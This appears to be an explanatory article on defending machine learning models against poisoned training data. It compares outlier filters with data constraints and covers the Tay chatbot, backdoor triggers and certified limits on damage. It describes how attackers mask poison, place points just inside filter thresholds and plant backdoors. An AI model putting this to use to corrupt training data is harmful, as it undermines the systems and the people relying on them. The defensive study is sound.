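# Outlier removal and data constraints as defences against poisoned training data

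## Poisoned training data and two ways of cleaning it

Data poisoning means planting or altering training examples so that a machine learning model trained on them will misbehave. The earliest of several defences is to clean the data before training starts. Outlier removal, also known as data sanitization, drops examples that differ sharply from the rest. A data constraint is a rule, set by people, about what the data may contain, such as a ban on sexist phrasing. The two methods often remove the same bad examples, but they miss different kinds of poison.

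### How examples shape a model

A spam filter that learns from examples starts without any rules about spam. Its makers collect messages that users reported and messages that users kept, and a training program works out which words are associated with each group. Daniel Lowd, who researches adversarial machine learning, wrote in The Conversation in 2018 that if people report many messages containing "urgent", "investment" and "payment", the algorithm becomes more likely to mark later messages with those words as spam.

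Most models follow the same pattern. The model contains adjustable numbers, written together as θ, and training looks for the values of θ that make the average error on the examples as small as possible:

average error = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here n is the number of examples, xᵢ is an input (a message), yᵢ is its label (spam or not), and ℓ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from the label. For a large language model, the input is text and the label is the next word. The sum matters for poisoning because each example adds one term to it, and the training program has no information about who wrote the example or why. Anyone who supplies examples therefore has some influence on θ.

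Suppose a spam filter has 10,000 training messages, and the word "meeting" occurs in 1,000 legitimate ones and 10 spam ones, so about 1 percent of messages with that word are spam. An attacker then sends 500 junk messages containing "meeting", and the recipients correctly report them all as spam. The spam share for "meeting" rises to 510 in 1,510, or 34 percent. A real filter weighs many words together, so one suspicious word isn't enough to mark a message as spam. But a single junk message can contain thousands of ordinary words, and it distorts the filter's estimate for each one.

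Those 500 messages are poisoned examples, or poison for short. The poisoning rate, ε, is their number as a share of the data. Researchers calculate it as a share of either the clean data, which gives 5 percent here, or the whole set including the poison, which gives 4.8 percent. The difference grows quickly as more poison is added. If an attacker adds as many messages as the clean set holds, the rate is 100 percent by the first method and 50 percent by the second. The junk messages are also clean-label poison, meaning that a person checking their labels would find them correct.

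### What attackers want

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) defines data poisoning as an adversary's control of a subset of the training data by inserting or modifying examples. The taxonomy classifies these attacks by the adversary's goal.

Some attackers try to raise a model's overall error rate, which NIST calls availability poisoning because it leaves victims without a usable system. The "meeting" example is a simplified version of an attack that Nelson and colleagues designed in 2008. They filled spam with long runs of words from legitimate mail, so that a filter trained on it rejected more and more good messages.

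In targeted poisoning, the attacker tries to change the model's answer on one or a few chosen inputs. For example, an attacker who wants a malware scanner to pass one program could submit several near-copies of it labelled "harmless". The scanner then learns the wrong answer for that program but still catches other malware. This method is enough for an attacker who controls the labels, so researchers mostly study the harder case, in which someone else assigns them.

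A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. Gu and colleagues built the first one, BadNets, in 2017. They added a small patch to some of the training images and changed those images' labels to a class of their choice. The classifier learned to assign any image with the patch to that class. Later researchers used sunglasses and earrings as triggers against face recognition. The attacker has to act twice, first to poison the training data and later to put the trigger in an input.

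How easy an attack is to notice depends largely on its aim. An availability attack usually shows up in the ordinary accuracy figures, as NIST points out, because it is meant to ruin them. But a model with a backdoor can still score well on ordinary tests.

This limits what a defender can do with trusted data, a smaller data set known to be free of poison, perhaps because people checked every item by hand. Lowd recommended measuring a new model's accuracy on such a set, because poor accuracy may mean the new training data is bad. This is a sensible test for a general rise in errors, but it will miss most backdoors, since a clean set contains no triggers, and it will miss a targeted attack unless the set includes the target.

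### What happened to Tay

The usual real-world example of poisoning is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Microsoft promoted it with the line "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets," according to Fortune (2016). Users, some of them organised on the message board 4chan, sent it racist and misogynistic messages. Tay soon began posting similar messages, and Microsoft took it offline in less than a day. By then it had produced more than 96,000 tweets, according to The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016).

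Microsoft explained the failure in more than one way. In a first emailed statement, printed by The Verge, it attributed the failure to learning: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". In a comment quoted in Quartz's *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk*, it instead blamed a coordinated effort by some users to "abuse Tay's commenting skills". On the Friday of that week Peter Lee, the vice president of Microsoft's research arm, apologised in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), where the company now said that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay". The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) noted that Lee blamed a "critical oversight" without specifying what Microsoft had overlooked. A vulnerability in a chatbot's commenting skills need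 not involve its training data.

Reporters did document one such vulnerability. If a user told Tay to "repeat after me", it would post whatever came next, without learning anything from it. Both The Verge and The Washington Post traced many of the worst tweets to this function. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* reproduced an exchange in which a user tried to get an anti-Semitic remark from Tay, which declined to comment, and then turned to "repeat after me".

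Russell Thomas, then a doctoral candidate in computational social science, argued in *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016) that the function came from ALICE, an old open-source library for scripted chatbots. *Repeat After Me*, a blog post, quotes his account that Microsoft had written some rules against trolls, for instance about the Gamergate controversy, but had failed to remove older rules that came with the library. This fits the near-identical replies about Gamergate that The Washington Post spotted. His account is still an inference from how Tay and similar bots behaved, and he allowed that the library might have been another of the same type.

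Other offensive posts came without any such command. Asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Tay may have picked this up from users that day. But New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* recounts that Tay's command of language also rested on anonymised public data and material by professional comedians, so the source of the answer may have been there before launch. Or the software may have reused stored user text without any retraining. MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft’s Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016) described a system built to work users' text into its responses, and objected to calling this "learning". Microsoft's website mentioned only "relevant public data" that it had "modeled, cleaned, and filtered", without any details that outsiders could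 check.

Most later writing treats it as settled that Tay learned from its conversations. Neff and Nagy (2016) start from that assumption in *Talking to Bots*. NIST calls Tay the first example of a real-world poisoning attack and describes the bot as updated in real time from its conversations. A July 2026 memorandum from INSS (2026), an Israeli security institute, lists Tay among the prominent cases. PromptRiskDB, which carries a version of a case study by the security organisation MITRE, goes further, saying that users skewed Tay's data through "repeat after me". That could be right if Microsoft fed the day's conversations back into training, but reports from the time don't establish that it did.

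So Tay is weaker evidence about poisoned data than one might expect from such a famous case. Cleaning the training data might have helped with Tay's unprompted posts, but it would not have stopped the posts that Tay repeated from users. A check on Tay's output before publication might have stopped those. NIST's other cases have a clearer link to training. Around the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt the classifier behind Gmail's spam filter. On VirusTotal, a service that pools suspicious files, somebody submitted altered samples of a ransomware family until the system misclassified it. Both systems kept updating on incoming data, so attackers could start supplying examples after release.

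### The moving standard and the fixed rule

In an article about Facebook's efforts to detect hate speech, Lowd used Tay as his example and assumed that its behaviour was learned. He wrote that the best defence, "when possible", is for people to put constraints on the system, for example by filtering out phrasing they consider sexist. He then discussed a check on trusted data, followed by outlier removal, which he claimed only makes poisoning "less effective". The article was for general readers and offered no experiment to support ranking constraints above outlier removal, but comparing the two defences shows a reason for it.

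Let D be the whole training set and z one example in it. Outlier removal gives z a score, s(z, D), for how unusual it is compared with the other data, and drops z if the score is above some threshold. A data constraint is a test, r(z), that z either passes or fails. The outlier score depends on the other examples in D, including the poisoned ones, while the constraint test depends only on z.

Sanitization relies on poisoned samples being, in NIST's words, "typically different than regular training samples". But an attacker who adds enough poison can change what counts as regular. For example, a filter might drop every point more than three standard deviations from the mean. If the clean points all sit at zero and a share p of the whole set is poison, all at the same point a distance d away, then the mean is pd and the standard deviation is d√(p(1 − p)). The poison lies (1 − p)d from the mean,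 which is √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations, whatever the value of d. This is almost 10 when p is 1 percent, so the filter removes every poisoned point, but exactly 3 when p is 10 percent, so it removes none of them.

This effect is called masking. The poison shifts the averages or spreads that the filter uses to pick out outliers, so it no longer looks unusual. Masking is even easier if the clean points also vary. Ten percent is a large share of poison, though, and a defender can choose statistics that are harder to shift. The defender can also compute the average and the spread from trusted data alone, so that the attacker can't influence them. But the trusted set must then represent everything legitimate in the training data, and a small set may not.

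Adding more poisoned data does not weaken a data constraint. If a rule bans a certain slur, it rejects the millionth message containing that slur just as it rejected the first. An attacker can, however, look for something that the people who wrote the rule did not foresee. Lowd mentions the spammers who wrote "Vi@gra" to get past filters looking for "Viagra", and people who use coded words for abuse can do the same. The people writing the rule also need to know what they are banning. Lowd notes that Facebook's moderators had trouble defining hate speech and applied the company's guidelines inconsistently. His qualification "when possible" has to allow for both difficulties.

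In the first example, a crude slur appears in a set of polite customer-service chats, and either defence would catch it. A filter that scores rare vocabulary will flag the message because hardly any others contain the word, and a rule against slurs will remove it.

Suppose instead that every third message in the chat logs contains the same slur, because trolls flooded the channel or its regulars have always talked that way. These messages are ordinary for that data, so the outlier filter keeps them, but the rule still removes them. If Tay did train on its conversations, its data on the first day may have looked like this, in which case a word list would have worked better than the filter.

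The last example is a polite message saying that the town library closes at five on Fridays, when it closes at eight. Both defences could miss it, because its vocabulary, length and tone resemble those of honest messages about opening hours, and it contains nothing that a rule against abusive language could match. An outlier filter might catch it if the filter compared claims instead of wording and the data contained enough correct statements about that library. A rule might also catch it, but someone would first have to know that the library's hours needed protecting.

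## How an outlier is measured and removed

Outlier filters work on numbers, so the defender must first turn each example into a list of numbers. For email, a common method is to choose a few dozen words and write 1 for each word that occurs in the message and 0 for each that doesn't. For a greyscale image, the list holds the brightness of every pixel. Each list is a point, x, in a space with one dimension per entry, and a filter can measure how far that point lies from others.

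*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes a defender who chooses a score and computes from the training data whatever the score needs, such as the average of each class. The defender then sets a threshold for each class, drops every example that scores above it, and trains the model on the rest. The feasible set consists of all the points that would pass, whether or not they occur in the data. The defender hopes that poison inside this set will be too similar to clean data to change the model much, so that an attacker would have to go outside it to do damage.

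### Scores for unusual points

The simplest score is the distance to the class centre. If μ_y is the average of all points with label y, the score is

s(x, y) = ‖x − μ_y‖

where the bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance. Spam stuffed with a whole dictionary would score high, because it contains nearly every word on the list and a typical spam message contains only a few. But the score adds up differences in all dimensions alike. An image of 784 pixels can differ slightly from the average in hundreds of them, and those harmless differences may outweigh a single one that matters.

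The slab score counts only differences along the line that joins the two class centres:

s(x, y) = |(μ₊ − μ₋) · (x − μ_y)|

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Suppose legitimate mail is centred at (0, 0) and spam at (10, 0), and two messages labelled legitimate lie at (8, 0) and (0, 8). Both are 8 away from their class centre, so they have the same distance score. The slab score is 80 for the message at (8, 0), which lies close to the spam centre and may have the wrong label. It is 0 for the message at (0, 8), and would still be 0 if that message lay at (0, 800).

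A class can also consist of two separate groups, with its centre in the empty space between them. A lone point in that space gets a low score by either method. To find such a point, a defender can measure the distance from each point to its k-th nearest neighbour; Koh and colleagues set k at 5. This catches isolated points anywhere, but it misses poisoned points that an attacker places close together, since they are each other's neighbours.

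Another approach looks for odd combinations of features. Suppose "invoice" and "payment" occur equally often in every clean message, so that all the clean points lie on a diagonal line. A message with six mentions of "invoice" and none of "payment" lies off that line. Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the k directions that account for as much of the data as possible. With those directions as the columns of a matrix V, the score is the length of what they leave unexplained:

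s(x) = ‖x − VVᵀx‖

For the message at (6, 0), the nearest point on the diagonal is (3, 3). The difference between them is (3, −3), which has a length of about 4.2. A message that mentions each word sixty times would score 0 despite the unusually high counts, because the two words appear in the usual proportion.

Defenders can also train a model once on all the data, including the poison, and use each example's loss as its outlier score. A high loss means the label contradicts what the model learned from the other examples. However, the model may have learned to fit the poison, in which case the poison's loss will be low.

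A defender can also identify outliers by density. The clustering method DBSCAN uses a radius r and a minimum count, MinPts. A point is a core point if more than MinPts points lie within r of it, and a border point if it isn't a core point but lies within r of one. All other points are outliers. Core points within r of each other form clusters, and a defender can keep only the largest cluster in each class. This also removes small, tight groups of poison that the neighbour score would miss, along with any small, tight groups of legitimate data. A related score, the local outlier factor, compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours, so it can allow for differences in density within a class.

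For text, there is a score that needs no distances. A language model gives a probability to each word in view of the words before it, and perplexity summarises how low those probabilities were:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁))

Here N is the number of words and wᵢ is the i-th word. If the model gave every word a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity is 50. Random strings and nonsense phrases inserted into ordinary sentences score high, but fluent false statements don't. If a library closes at eight, the false sentence "the library closes at five" is about as predictable as the true one. The language model has usually learned from other text, so poison in the new data can't change how the model scores it, but an unfamiliar dialect or a list of chemical names may score as high as gibberish.

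### Setting the threshold

Whatever the score, the defender must choose a threshold above which the filter removes examples. The true positive rate is the share of poisoned examples that the filter removes, and the false positive rate is the share of clean examples that it removes. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never reduce it. The amount of clean data lost in removing more poison depends on how much the scores of clean and poisoned examples overlap.

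Koh and colleagues set the threshold so that the filter removes the 5 percent of each class with the highest scores. Suppose a class has 1,000 clean examples and 30 poisoned ones. The filter then removes about 51 examples, and at least 21 of them are clean even if it finds all the poison. If the attacker adds 80 poisoned examples instead, the filter removes 54 examples, so at least 26 poisoned ones remain. If there is no attack, the filter still removes 50 clean examples.

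Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018), in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, avoided the quota by using trusted data. They scored a small set of checked examples and set the threshold so that, say, 99 percent of them would pass. The filter then applies the same threshold to new data. It should discard about 1 percent of the clean examples however much poison arrives, and there is no limit on how much poison it can remove.

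Suppose a defender wants to estimate the mean of 97 clean values that average 0 and all lie within 3 of it. Adding three poisoned values at 20 moves the mean to 60/100, or 0.6. If the defender knows from trusted data that the centre is 0 and drops everything more than 3 away from it, this removes the poisoned values and the mean returns to 0. But if the attacker places the three values at exactly 3, they stay in the data and move the mean to 9/100, or 0.09.

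The cut limits how far each point can pull the mean, but an attacker can still place points just inside it, and more points will do more damage. A cut at 2 would reduce the effect of three surviving points to roughly 0.06, but it would also remove every clean value that lies between 2 and 3 from the centre. If most of those values lay on one side, removing them would itself move the mean.

### Judging points by their effect on the model

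With all the scores so far, the defender ranks the examples once. Trimming, which Jagielski and colleagues introduced in 2018 for regression (models that predict a number instead of a class), ranks them repeatedly. The defender guesses the poisoning rate and fits the model to a random part of the data, leaving out as many points as they guess are poisoned. They then measure the error on every point, keep those with the smallest errors, and fit the model again, repeating these steps until the selection stops changing. Each round should reduce the poison's influence on the model, which makes the remaining poison stand out more than it would in a single pass with the loss score.

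The guess of the poisoning rate matters a great deal. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, set the true rate at 4 percent of the clean data and tried guesses from 0 to 10 percent. Errors on new data rose when the guess was too low, because poison stayed in the data, and when it was too high, because trimming removed good points that the model needed. To choose a guess, they ran the trimming with a series of guesses and measured the error on the points that remained. This error falls steeply while raising the guess still removes poison and then levels off, so they took the guess at which it levelled off.

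Müller and colleagues tested trimming on data for predicting doses of warfarin, a blood thinner that causes bleeding if the dose is too high and fails to prevent clots if it is too low. Each of the 59 contributors had supplied an average of 1.7 percent of the data, so the researchers added 2 percent poison, about as much as one dishonest contributor could. For the median of seven models, the average error in the dose rose from 8.49 to 11.07, and about a fifth fewer patients would have received a dose within 20 percent of the right one. Trimming reduced the error to 8.51. The poisoned doses were easy to find because they lay at the far end of the permitted range. Trimming made little difference for one of the models, Huber regression, which gives less weight to large errors. The poison had raised its error only from 8.40 to 8.46.

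Trimming finds a good set of points to remove, but it may not be the best one. Trying every set soon becomes impractical, because there are 161,700 ways to remove 3 points out of 100 and more than 10⁵⁷ ways to remove 30 out of 1,000. A shortcut is unlikely to exist for the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that looks for the widest gap between two classes. Ding, Yang and Huang (2020) proved in *Defending SVMs against Poisoning Attacks* that choosing which z of n points to remove to leave the widest gap is NP-complete. This means that a fast method for it would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast method. The problem is NP-complete even in the simplest case, in which the SVM separates a set of points from the origin.

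The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a set of points. Solving the puzzle means deciding whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies every condition in a list. For each variable, the proof places two points on opposite sides of the origin, one for "true" and one for "false", and it adds another point for each condition. No plane can separate both points of a pair from the origin, so the defender has to drop one point from each pair, and the proof sets z so that this uses up the whole allowance. The point left in each pair then gives that variable's value. The gap reaches a certain width only if these values satisfy all the conditions, so anyone who could quickly find the best points to drop could also quickly solve the puzzle.

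Unless such puzzles turn out to be easy, the theorem also rules out any efficient method that comes as close to the best answer as the defender likes. It doesn't rule out rougher approximations. It also concerns the hardest possible data sets, so trimming may still do well on ordinary ones.

RONI, short for "reject on negative impact", directly tests whether a training example does harm. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues proposed it in 2008 in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, together with their dictionary attack. To test a message, they drew 20 training messages and 50 validation messages from the existing mail, trained one filter with the suspect message and one without it, and compared the two filters' mistakes on the validation messages. They did this five times and averaged the results. A single bad message has a visible effect when there are only 20 others in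 training, but it wouldn't among 10,000.

Each dictionary message reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by an average of at least 6.8, out of about 25 in the validation set. None of the 120 ordinary spam messages reduced it by more than 4.4. A threshold between the two figures separated the groups perfectly, although Nelson and colleagues called these experiments preliminary. The gap is also fairly small, and ordinary spam did surprising damage with such a tiny training set.

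RONI failed against the other attack, which aimed to block one particular future email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The validation messages didn't include that email, so the harm didn't show up. Accuracy checks on trusted data have the same limitation. RONI also takes a lot of computation, since the defender has to train new models for every message tested.

### Tests against attacks that ignore the filter

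The best evidence for outlier removal comes from attacks designed to damage the model with no attempt to evade detection. Koh and colleagues report that none of the existing attacks they tested got past their filters. Paudice and colleagues explain why to expect this with linear classifiers, which score an input by a weighted sum of its features. The further out a poisoned point lies, the larger its error can be and the more it changes the model. An attacker who considers only the damage will therefore place poisoned points at the edge of the permitted range, where they are easy to detect.

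They tested this on Spambase, a collection of emails described by 54 words, and on the ones and sevens from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They built an outlier detector for each class from trusted data, and the results below use a threshold at the 99th percentile. The attacker knew the training data and the learning method. The poisoning rate of 20 percent is a share of the clean training data, and the other figures are the percentage of test examples the classifier got wrong.

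| Filter | Spambase, no poison | Spambase, 20% poison | MNIST, no poison | MNIST, 20% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 19.5 | 3.7 | 39.1 |
| Distance to 5th neighbour | 11.4 | 11.4 | 3.9 | 7.0 |
| Local outlier factor | 11.1 | 11.1 | 4.1 | 7.9 |

On Spambase, these filters removed almost all of the attack's effect. On MNIST they prevented most of the damage, but the error was still nearly twice as high as without poison. Some poison probably got through, because the same filters barely raised the error when there was no attack, so losing clean data explains little of the increase. A stricter threshold didn't help. With the local outlier factor at the 90th percentile, the MNIST error under attack was 15.5 percent, though it varied widely between runs.

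In the experiment, the defender had as many trusted examples for the filter as there were separate training examples for the classifier, 200 of each on Spambase and 800 of each on MNIST. Someone with that much trusted data could train on it and ignore the untrusted data. The method makes more sense when the trusted set is much smaller than the untrusted one, and these results don't show how well it would work then.

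Changing labels at random was a weaker attack but harder to filter. On Spambase, with 20 percent poison, it raised the error to 18.0 percent without a filter and 14.9 percent with one. An email with a changed label is still a real email, so it usually lies closer to the rest of its new class than a specially built point does.

Three members of the same team, Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), designed a separate defence for this case in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*. It corrects suspicious labels instead of dropping the examples. The defence finds the nearest neighbours of each training point and, if a large enough share of them have the same label, gives the point that label. They trained on 100 examples from each of three data sets, and their attacker chose which labels to change to do the most damage. Changing 20 percent of the labels multiplied the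 error by 2.8 on breast cancer data, by 6.0 on MNIST and by 4.5 on Spambase. Relabelling brought the error close to its level before the attack on all three. Without an attack, relabelling made the classifier slightly worse because it changed some correct labels.

A later test was less favourable. Müller, Roschmann and Böttinger (2021), in *Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested versions of both defences with a small neural network on seven data sets in which 10 percent of the examples were poison. They used the neighbours' labels to reject examples instead of relabelling them. On average, the distance filter missed 36 percent of the poison, the local outlier factor 31 percent and the rule based on neighbours' labels 18 percent. These percentages are converted from the paper's figures, which give errors as shares of the whole data set. Because a tenth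 of the data was poison, a figure of 0.036 for missed poison means that 36 percent of it was missed.

On Spambase, the distance filter missed 97 percent of the poisoned examples, even though a similar filter had worked almost perfectly on the same collection three years earlier. The two experiments used different attacks and prepared the emails differently, and either difference could explain the gap. Still, the contrast shows that a filter's success against one attack is weak evidence that it will stop another.

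Müller and colleagues proposed a variant of the loss score. They trained the network on all the data and sorted the examples by the probability it gave to each example's own label. They removed the examples below the point where the probability rose most steeply, then retrained and repeated the process. This method needs neither trusted data nor a guess at the poisoning rate. It raised average accuracy from 89 to 94 percent, compared with 96 percent before the attack, and discarded about 2 percent of the data when there was no poison. They claim in their summary that it at least halves both kinds of mistake compared with earlier defences, but in their table it missed 22 percent of the poison, while the neighbour rule missed 18 percent.

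The evidence for DBSCAN is partly theoretical. Ding and colleagues proved that the largest cluster will be exactly the clean data if the clean points fill a smooth, connected region densely enough and every poisoned point lies far enough outside it. The number of clean points needed can be very large, and it rises steeply with the number of independent ways the data can vary. There may be far fewer of these than there are features. For example, a thousand pixels that always brighten and darken together vary in only one way.

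They generated points on two curved surfaces, trained SVMs on them, and compared DBSCAN with the class-centre, slab, loss and neighbour filters. Most methods lost accuracy as the surfaces became more complicated, while extra dimensions in the surrounding space had much less effect. DBSCAN was the most robust as the share of poisoned data grew. It also identified the poison more accurately than the class-centre and slab filters, and the loss and neighbour filters found very little of it.

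This comparison favours DBSCAN in two ways. Ding and colleagues adjusted MinPts until the number of points outside the largest cluster matched the number of poisoned points, a number a real defender wouldn't know. They also used an attack that Koh and colleagues had designed to evade the other filters, without accounting for DBSCAN. An attacker who expected DBSCAN might try to connect the poison to the main cluster with a chain of closely spaced points.

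### Outliers that are not poison

None of these scores measures whether someone planted an example. Among the handwritten digits, a worker may label a clear seven "one" by mistake. The scanner may leave a smudge, which is noise. A seven with a bar through its stem, as many Europeans write it, may be rare in the data but has the correct label. All three images can lie equally far from the centre of their labelled class and have a high loss, but the defender should correct the first, drop the second and keep the third.

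Comparing an example with both classes helps somewhat. The mislabelled seven lies among other sevens, so its neighbours show the right label, whereas the smudge has no close neighbours in either class. If the data contain only one or two barred sevens, a barred seven may have no close neighbours either, and its position then doesn't distinguish it from the smudge. Müller and colleagues expect their own method to do worse when one class is much smaller than another, because the model learns too little about the small class to recognise examples of it.

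Poison also differs from accidental errors in how it arises. A scanner produces its smudges independently, so they tend to be scattered, and most outlier detectors were designed to find scattered points. Koh and colleagues point out that an attacker can choose all the poisoned points together, so that each one makes the others look normal. A filter that does well on accidental errors may therefore still miss poison.

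## How much damage poison can do inside the filter's limits

In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) looked for an upper limit on the harm any attacker could do with points the filter lets through, instead of relying on tests against known attacks. The limit was low for some data sets and high for others.

### What gets through

The most damage poison can do depends on the feasible set, F, which contains every point that the filter or data constraint would accept. Steinhardt and colleagues give the example of a text classifier that accepts only documents whose words are all on an approved list. This rule fixes F in advance, but if the defender computes the filter from the training data, poison can change F.

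A defender who applies several tests keeps only the points that pass them all, so each test can only make F smaller. Some tests follow from the type of data. In the handwritten-digit images that Koh and colleagues used, each pixel's brightness must lie between 0 and 1. In an email turned into word counts, every entry must be a non-negative whole number. These rules still leave the attacker a lot of room. For example, word counts don't record word order, so a list of counts can pass even if nobody could arrange the words into a readable message.

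Steinhardt and colleagues combined two filters, which use the distance and slab scores. A point x with label y passes if

‖x − μ_y‖ ≤ r_y (the sphere condition)

|(x − μ_y) · (μ_y − μ₋y)| ≤ s_y (the slab condition)

Here μ_y is the centre of the point's own class, μ₋y is the centre of the other class, and r_y and s_y are thresholds. In two dimensions, the sphere is a disc around the class centre and the slab is a strip running across it, so F is the part of the disc inside the strip. In their first experiments, the researchers used the true class centres, which a real defender wouldn't know. They reasoned that if poison can do damage even under this ideal filter, defenders should worry about ordinary filters.

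They also assumed that the attacker knows the clean training data and the defender's whole method. The attacker can add examples, up to a fraction ε of the size of the clean data, but can't alter the existing ones. These assumptions favour the attacker, but a defence that relies on secrecy fails once someone learns how it works.

### An upper limit on the damage

The classifier in these experiments is an SVM. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, which gives θ · x. A positive total means one class (y = +1) and a negative total means the other (y = −1). Training uses the hinge loss:

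ℓ(θ; x, y) = max(0, 1 − y θ · x)

The loss is 0 for a point well on the correct side of the boundary and 1 for a point exactly on it, and it grows without limit as a point moves further onto the wrong side. Every misclassified point has a loss of at least 1, so the average loss is never smaller than the error rate. An upper limit on the average loss is therefore also an upper limit on the error rate.

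The defender wants to know the worst average loss on new data that an attacker could cause. Steinhardt and colleagues replace this with a quantity they can calculate. They start by using the loss on the clean training data, C(θ), in place of the loss on new data. They then add the loss on the poison, which can't make the total smaller because no loss is negative. They also suppose that the filter removes none of the clean examples. The defender's training program then looks for the θ that makes exactly this total as small as possible. If P is the set of poisoned points and n is the number of clean examples, the worst case is

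M = max over P in F of min over θ of [ C(θ) + (1/n) · Σ ℓ(θ; poisoned points) ]

Calculating M directly would mean training a model on every possible set of poison. Exchanging the maximum and the minimum makes the problem much easier. In M, the attacker chooses the poison and the defender then fits the best model to it. After the exchange, the defender must commit to a model before the attacker chooses. The attacker can then do at least as much damage, because the defender can no longer respond, so the result is an upper limit on M.

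Once the model is fixed, the attacker's best choice is also simple. It is to find the point in F with the largest loss and use it for all εn poisoned examples. This adds ε times that loss to the total, so

M ≤ min over θ of [ C(θ) + ε · max over (x, y) in F of ℓ(θ; x, y) ]

Suppose the attacker can add poison equal to 3 percent of the clean data. One model has a clean loss of 0.02 and a highest loss of 4 on any point in F, so the bracket comes to 0.02 + 0.03 × 4 = 0.14. Another model has a clean loss of 0.05 and a loss of at most 1 on every point in F, which gives 0.05 + 0.03 × 1 = 0.08. Every model provides a valid limit, and the lowest is the most informative. No attack could therefore push the total above 0.08, so the trained model would get at most 8 percent of the clean training examples wrong.

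For the hinge loss, the exchange doesn't give a limit far above M. The hinge loss is convex, which means that the average of two models never has a higher loss than the average of their two losses. Steinhardt and colleagues look for the lowest upper limit step by step. At each step they find the point in F with the largest loss under the current model, add it to a list, and adjust the model slightly to reduce the bracket. After εn steps, the list is a possible attack, and the loss it causes is a lower limit on M. They prove that the gap between the two limits is no larger than the average regret, which measures how much worse the changing models did than the best single model on the same points. Standard learning methods make this average shrink towards zero as the number of steps grows.

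The result depends on two assumptions. First, the training data must resemble the new data closely enough for the loss on one to predict the loss on the other. This can fail when a model has many features and few examples, although a penalty on large weights helps. Second, the filter must leave the clean data nearly unchanged. Steinhardt and colleagues mention thresholds that would remove 30 percent of the data, which could easily include examples needed for training. Because these assumptions may not hold, the limits they call certificates are approximate.

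They also recommend the method for comparing defences at the design stage, because a defender needs the clean data to calculate the limit. The limit doesn't cover neural networks, whose losses aren't convex. It applies to the average error, so a classifier could stay within it and still let through every email from one spammer.

### Why images held up and text did not

Steinhardt and colleagues tested two image datasets and two text datasets. MNIST-1-7 contains handwritten ones and sevens. Dogfish contains photographs of dogs and fish, which the neural network Inception-v3 had converted into lists of 2,048 numbers. Enron contains legitimate and spam emails, and IMDB contains film reviews to classify as favourable or unfavourable. The table shows three results for the filter based on the true class centres, with the amount of poison given as a share of the clean data.

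| Data set | Training examples | Features | Poison | Error without poison | Highest error from an attack | Upper limit on error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 13,007 | 784 | 30% | 1% | 4% | 7% |
| Dogfish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 30% | 1% | 4% | 10% |
| IMDB | 25,000 | 89,527 | 3% | 12% | 23% | no useful limit |

On the images, an attacker could do little harm even by adding poisoned examples equal to almost a third of the clean set. The strongest attack placed most of the poison around a single point on the edge of F, although the attacker could have spread it anywhere in F. Two older attacks did less damage. One inserted copies of clean points with the opposite label, and the other moved the poisoned points step by step in directions that raised the test loss.

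On IMDB, a tenth as much poison nearly doubled the error, and Enron was also much easier to attack than the image datasets. For both text datasets, the upper limit on the damage was far above what the best attack achieved. Steinhardt and colleagues had to ignore the rule that word counts are whole numbers when they calculated the limit, which made F larger than it really is. The attack had to obey that rule, and their software could search for good whole-number points but couldn't guarantee finding the best ones. The true worst case for IMDB could therefore be well above 23 percent.

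They attribute the difference to the large number of irrelevant features in text. Suppose that each feature of the clean data varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. The squared deviations add up, so with d features a typical point lies about √d from the centre. The sphere's radius must be about that large, or the filter will discard most of the clean data. An attacker can use the whole distance on a single feature, shifting it by 10 standard deviations when there are 100 features and by 100 when there are 10,000. The slab condition limits shifts along the line between the class centres, but not in other directions. It also works best when the centres are far apart, as they are for ones and sevens, but in IMDB they are close together compared with the spread of the reviews.

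The number of features isn't the whole explanation, since Dogfish held up despite having more than twice as many as MNIST-1-7 and only 1,800 examples. Koh and colleagues left open what makes a data set easy to attack. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (Suya, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives a partial answer. It analyses the best possible attack on two bell-shaped classes, then derives limits on the damage for data in general. A linear classifier resists poison if its classes are far apart, each class varies little, and the set of permitted points is small, all measured along the direction the classifier uses to separate the classes. By this account, Dogfish may have held up because Inception-v3 had already separated the dogs from the fish.

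Suya and colleagues also ran the best known attacks without any filter, using poison equal to 3 percent of the clean data. On each data set the attacks did about equally well, which suggests that the data mattered more than the choice of attack. The error rose by less than 4 percentage points on MNIST-1-7, by about 9 on Dogfish and by more than 30 on Enron. To see whether a classifier that starts with few mistakes is safer, they also removed the 3 percent of Enron emails closest to the classifier's boundary, but the error still rose by more than 30 points.

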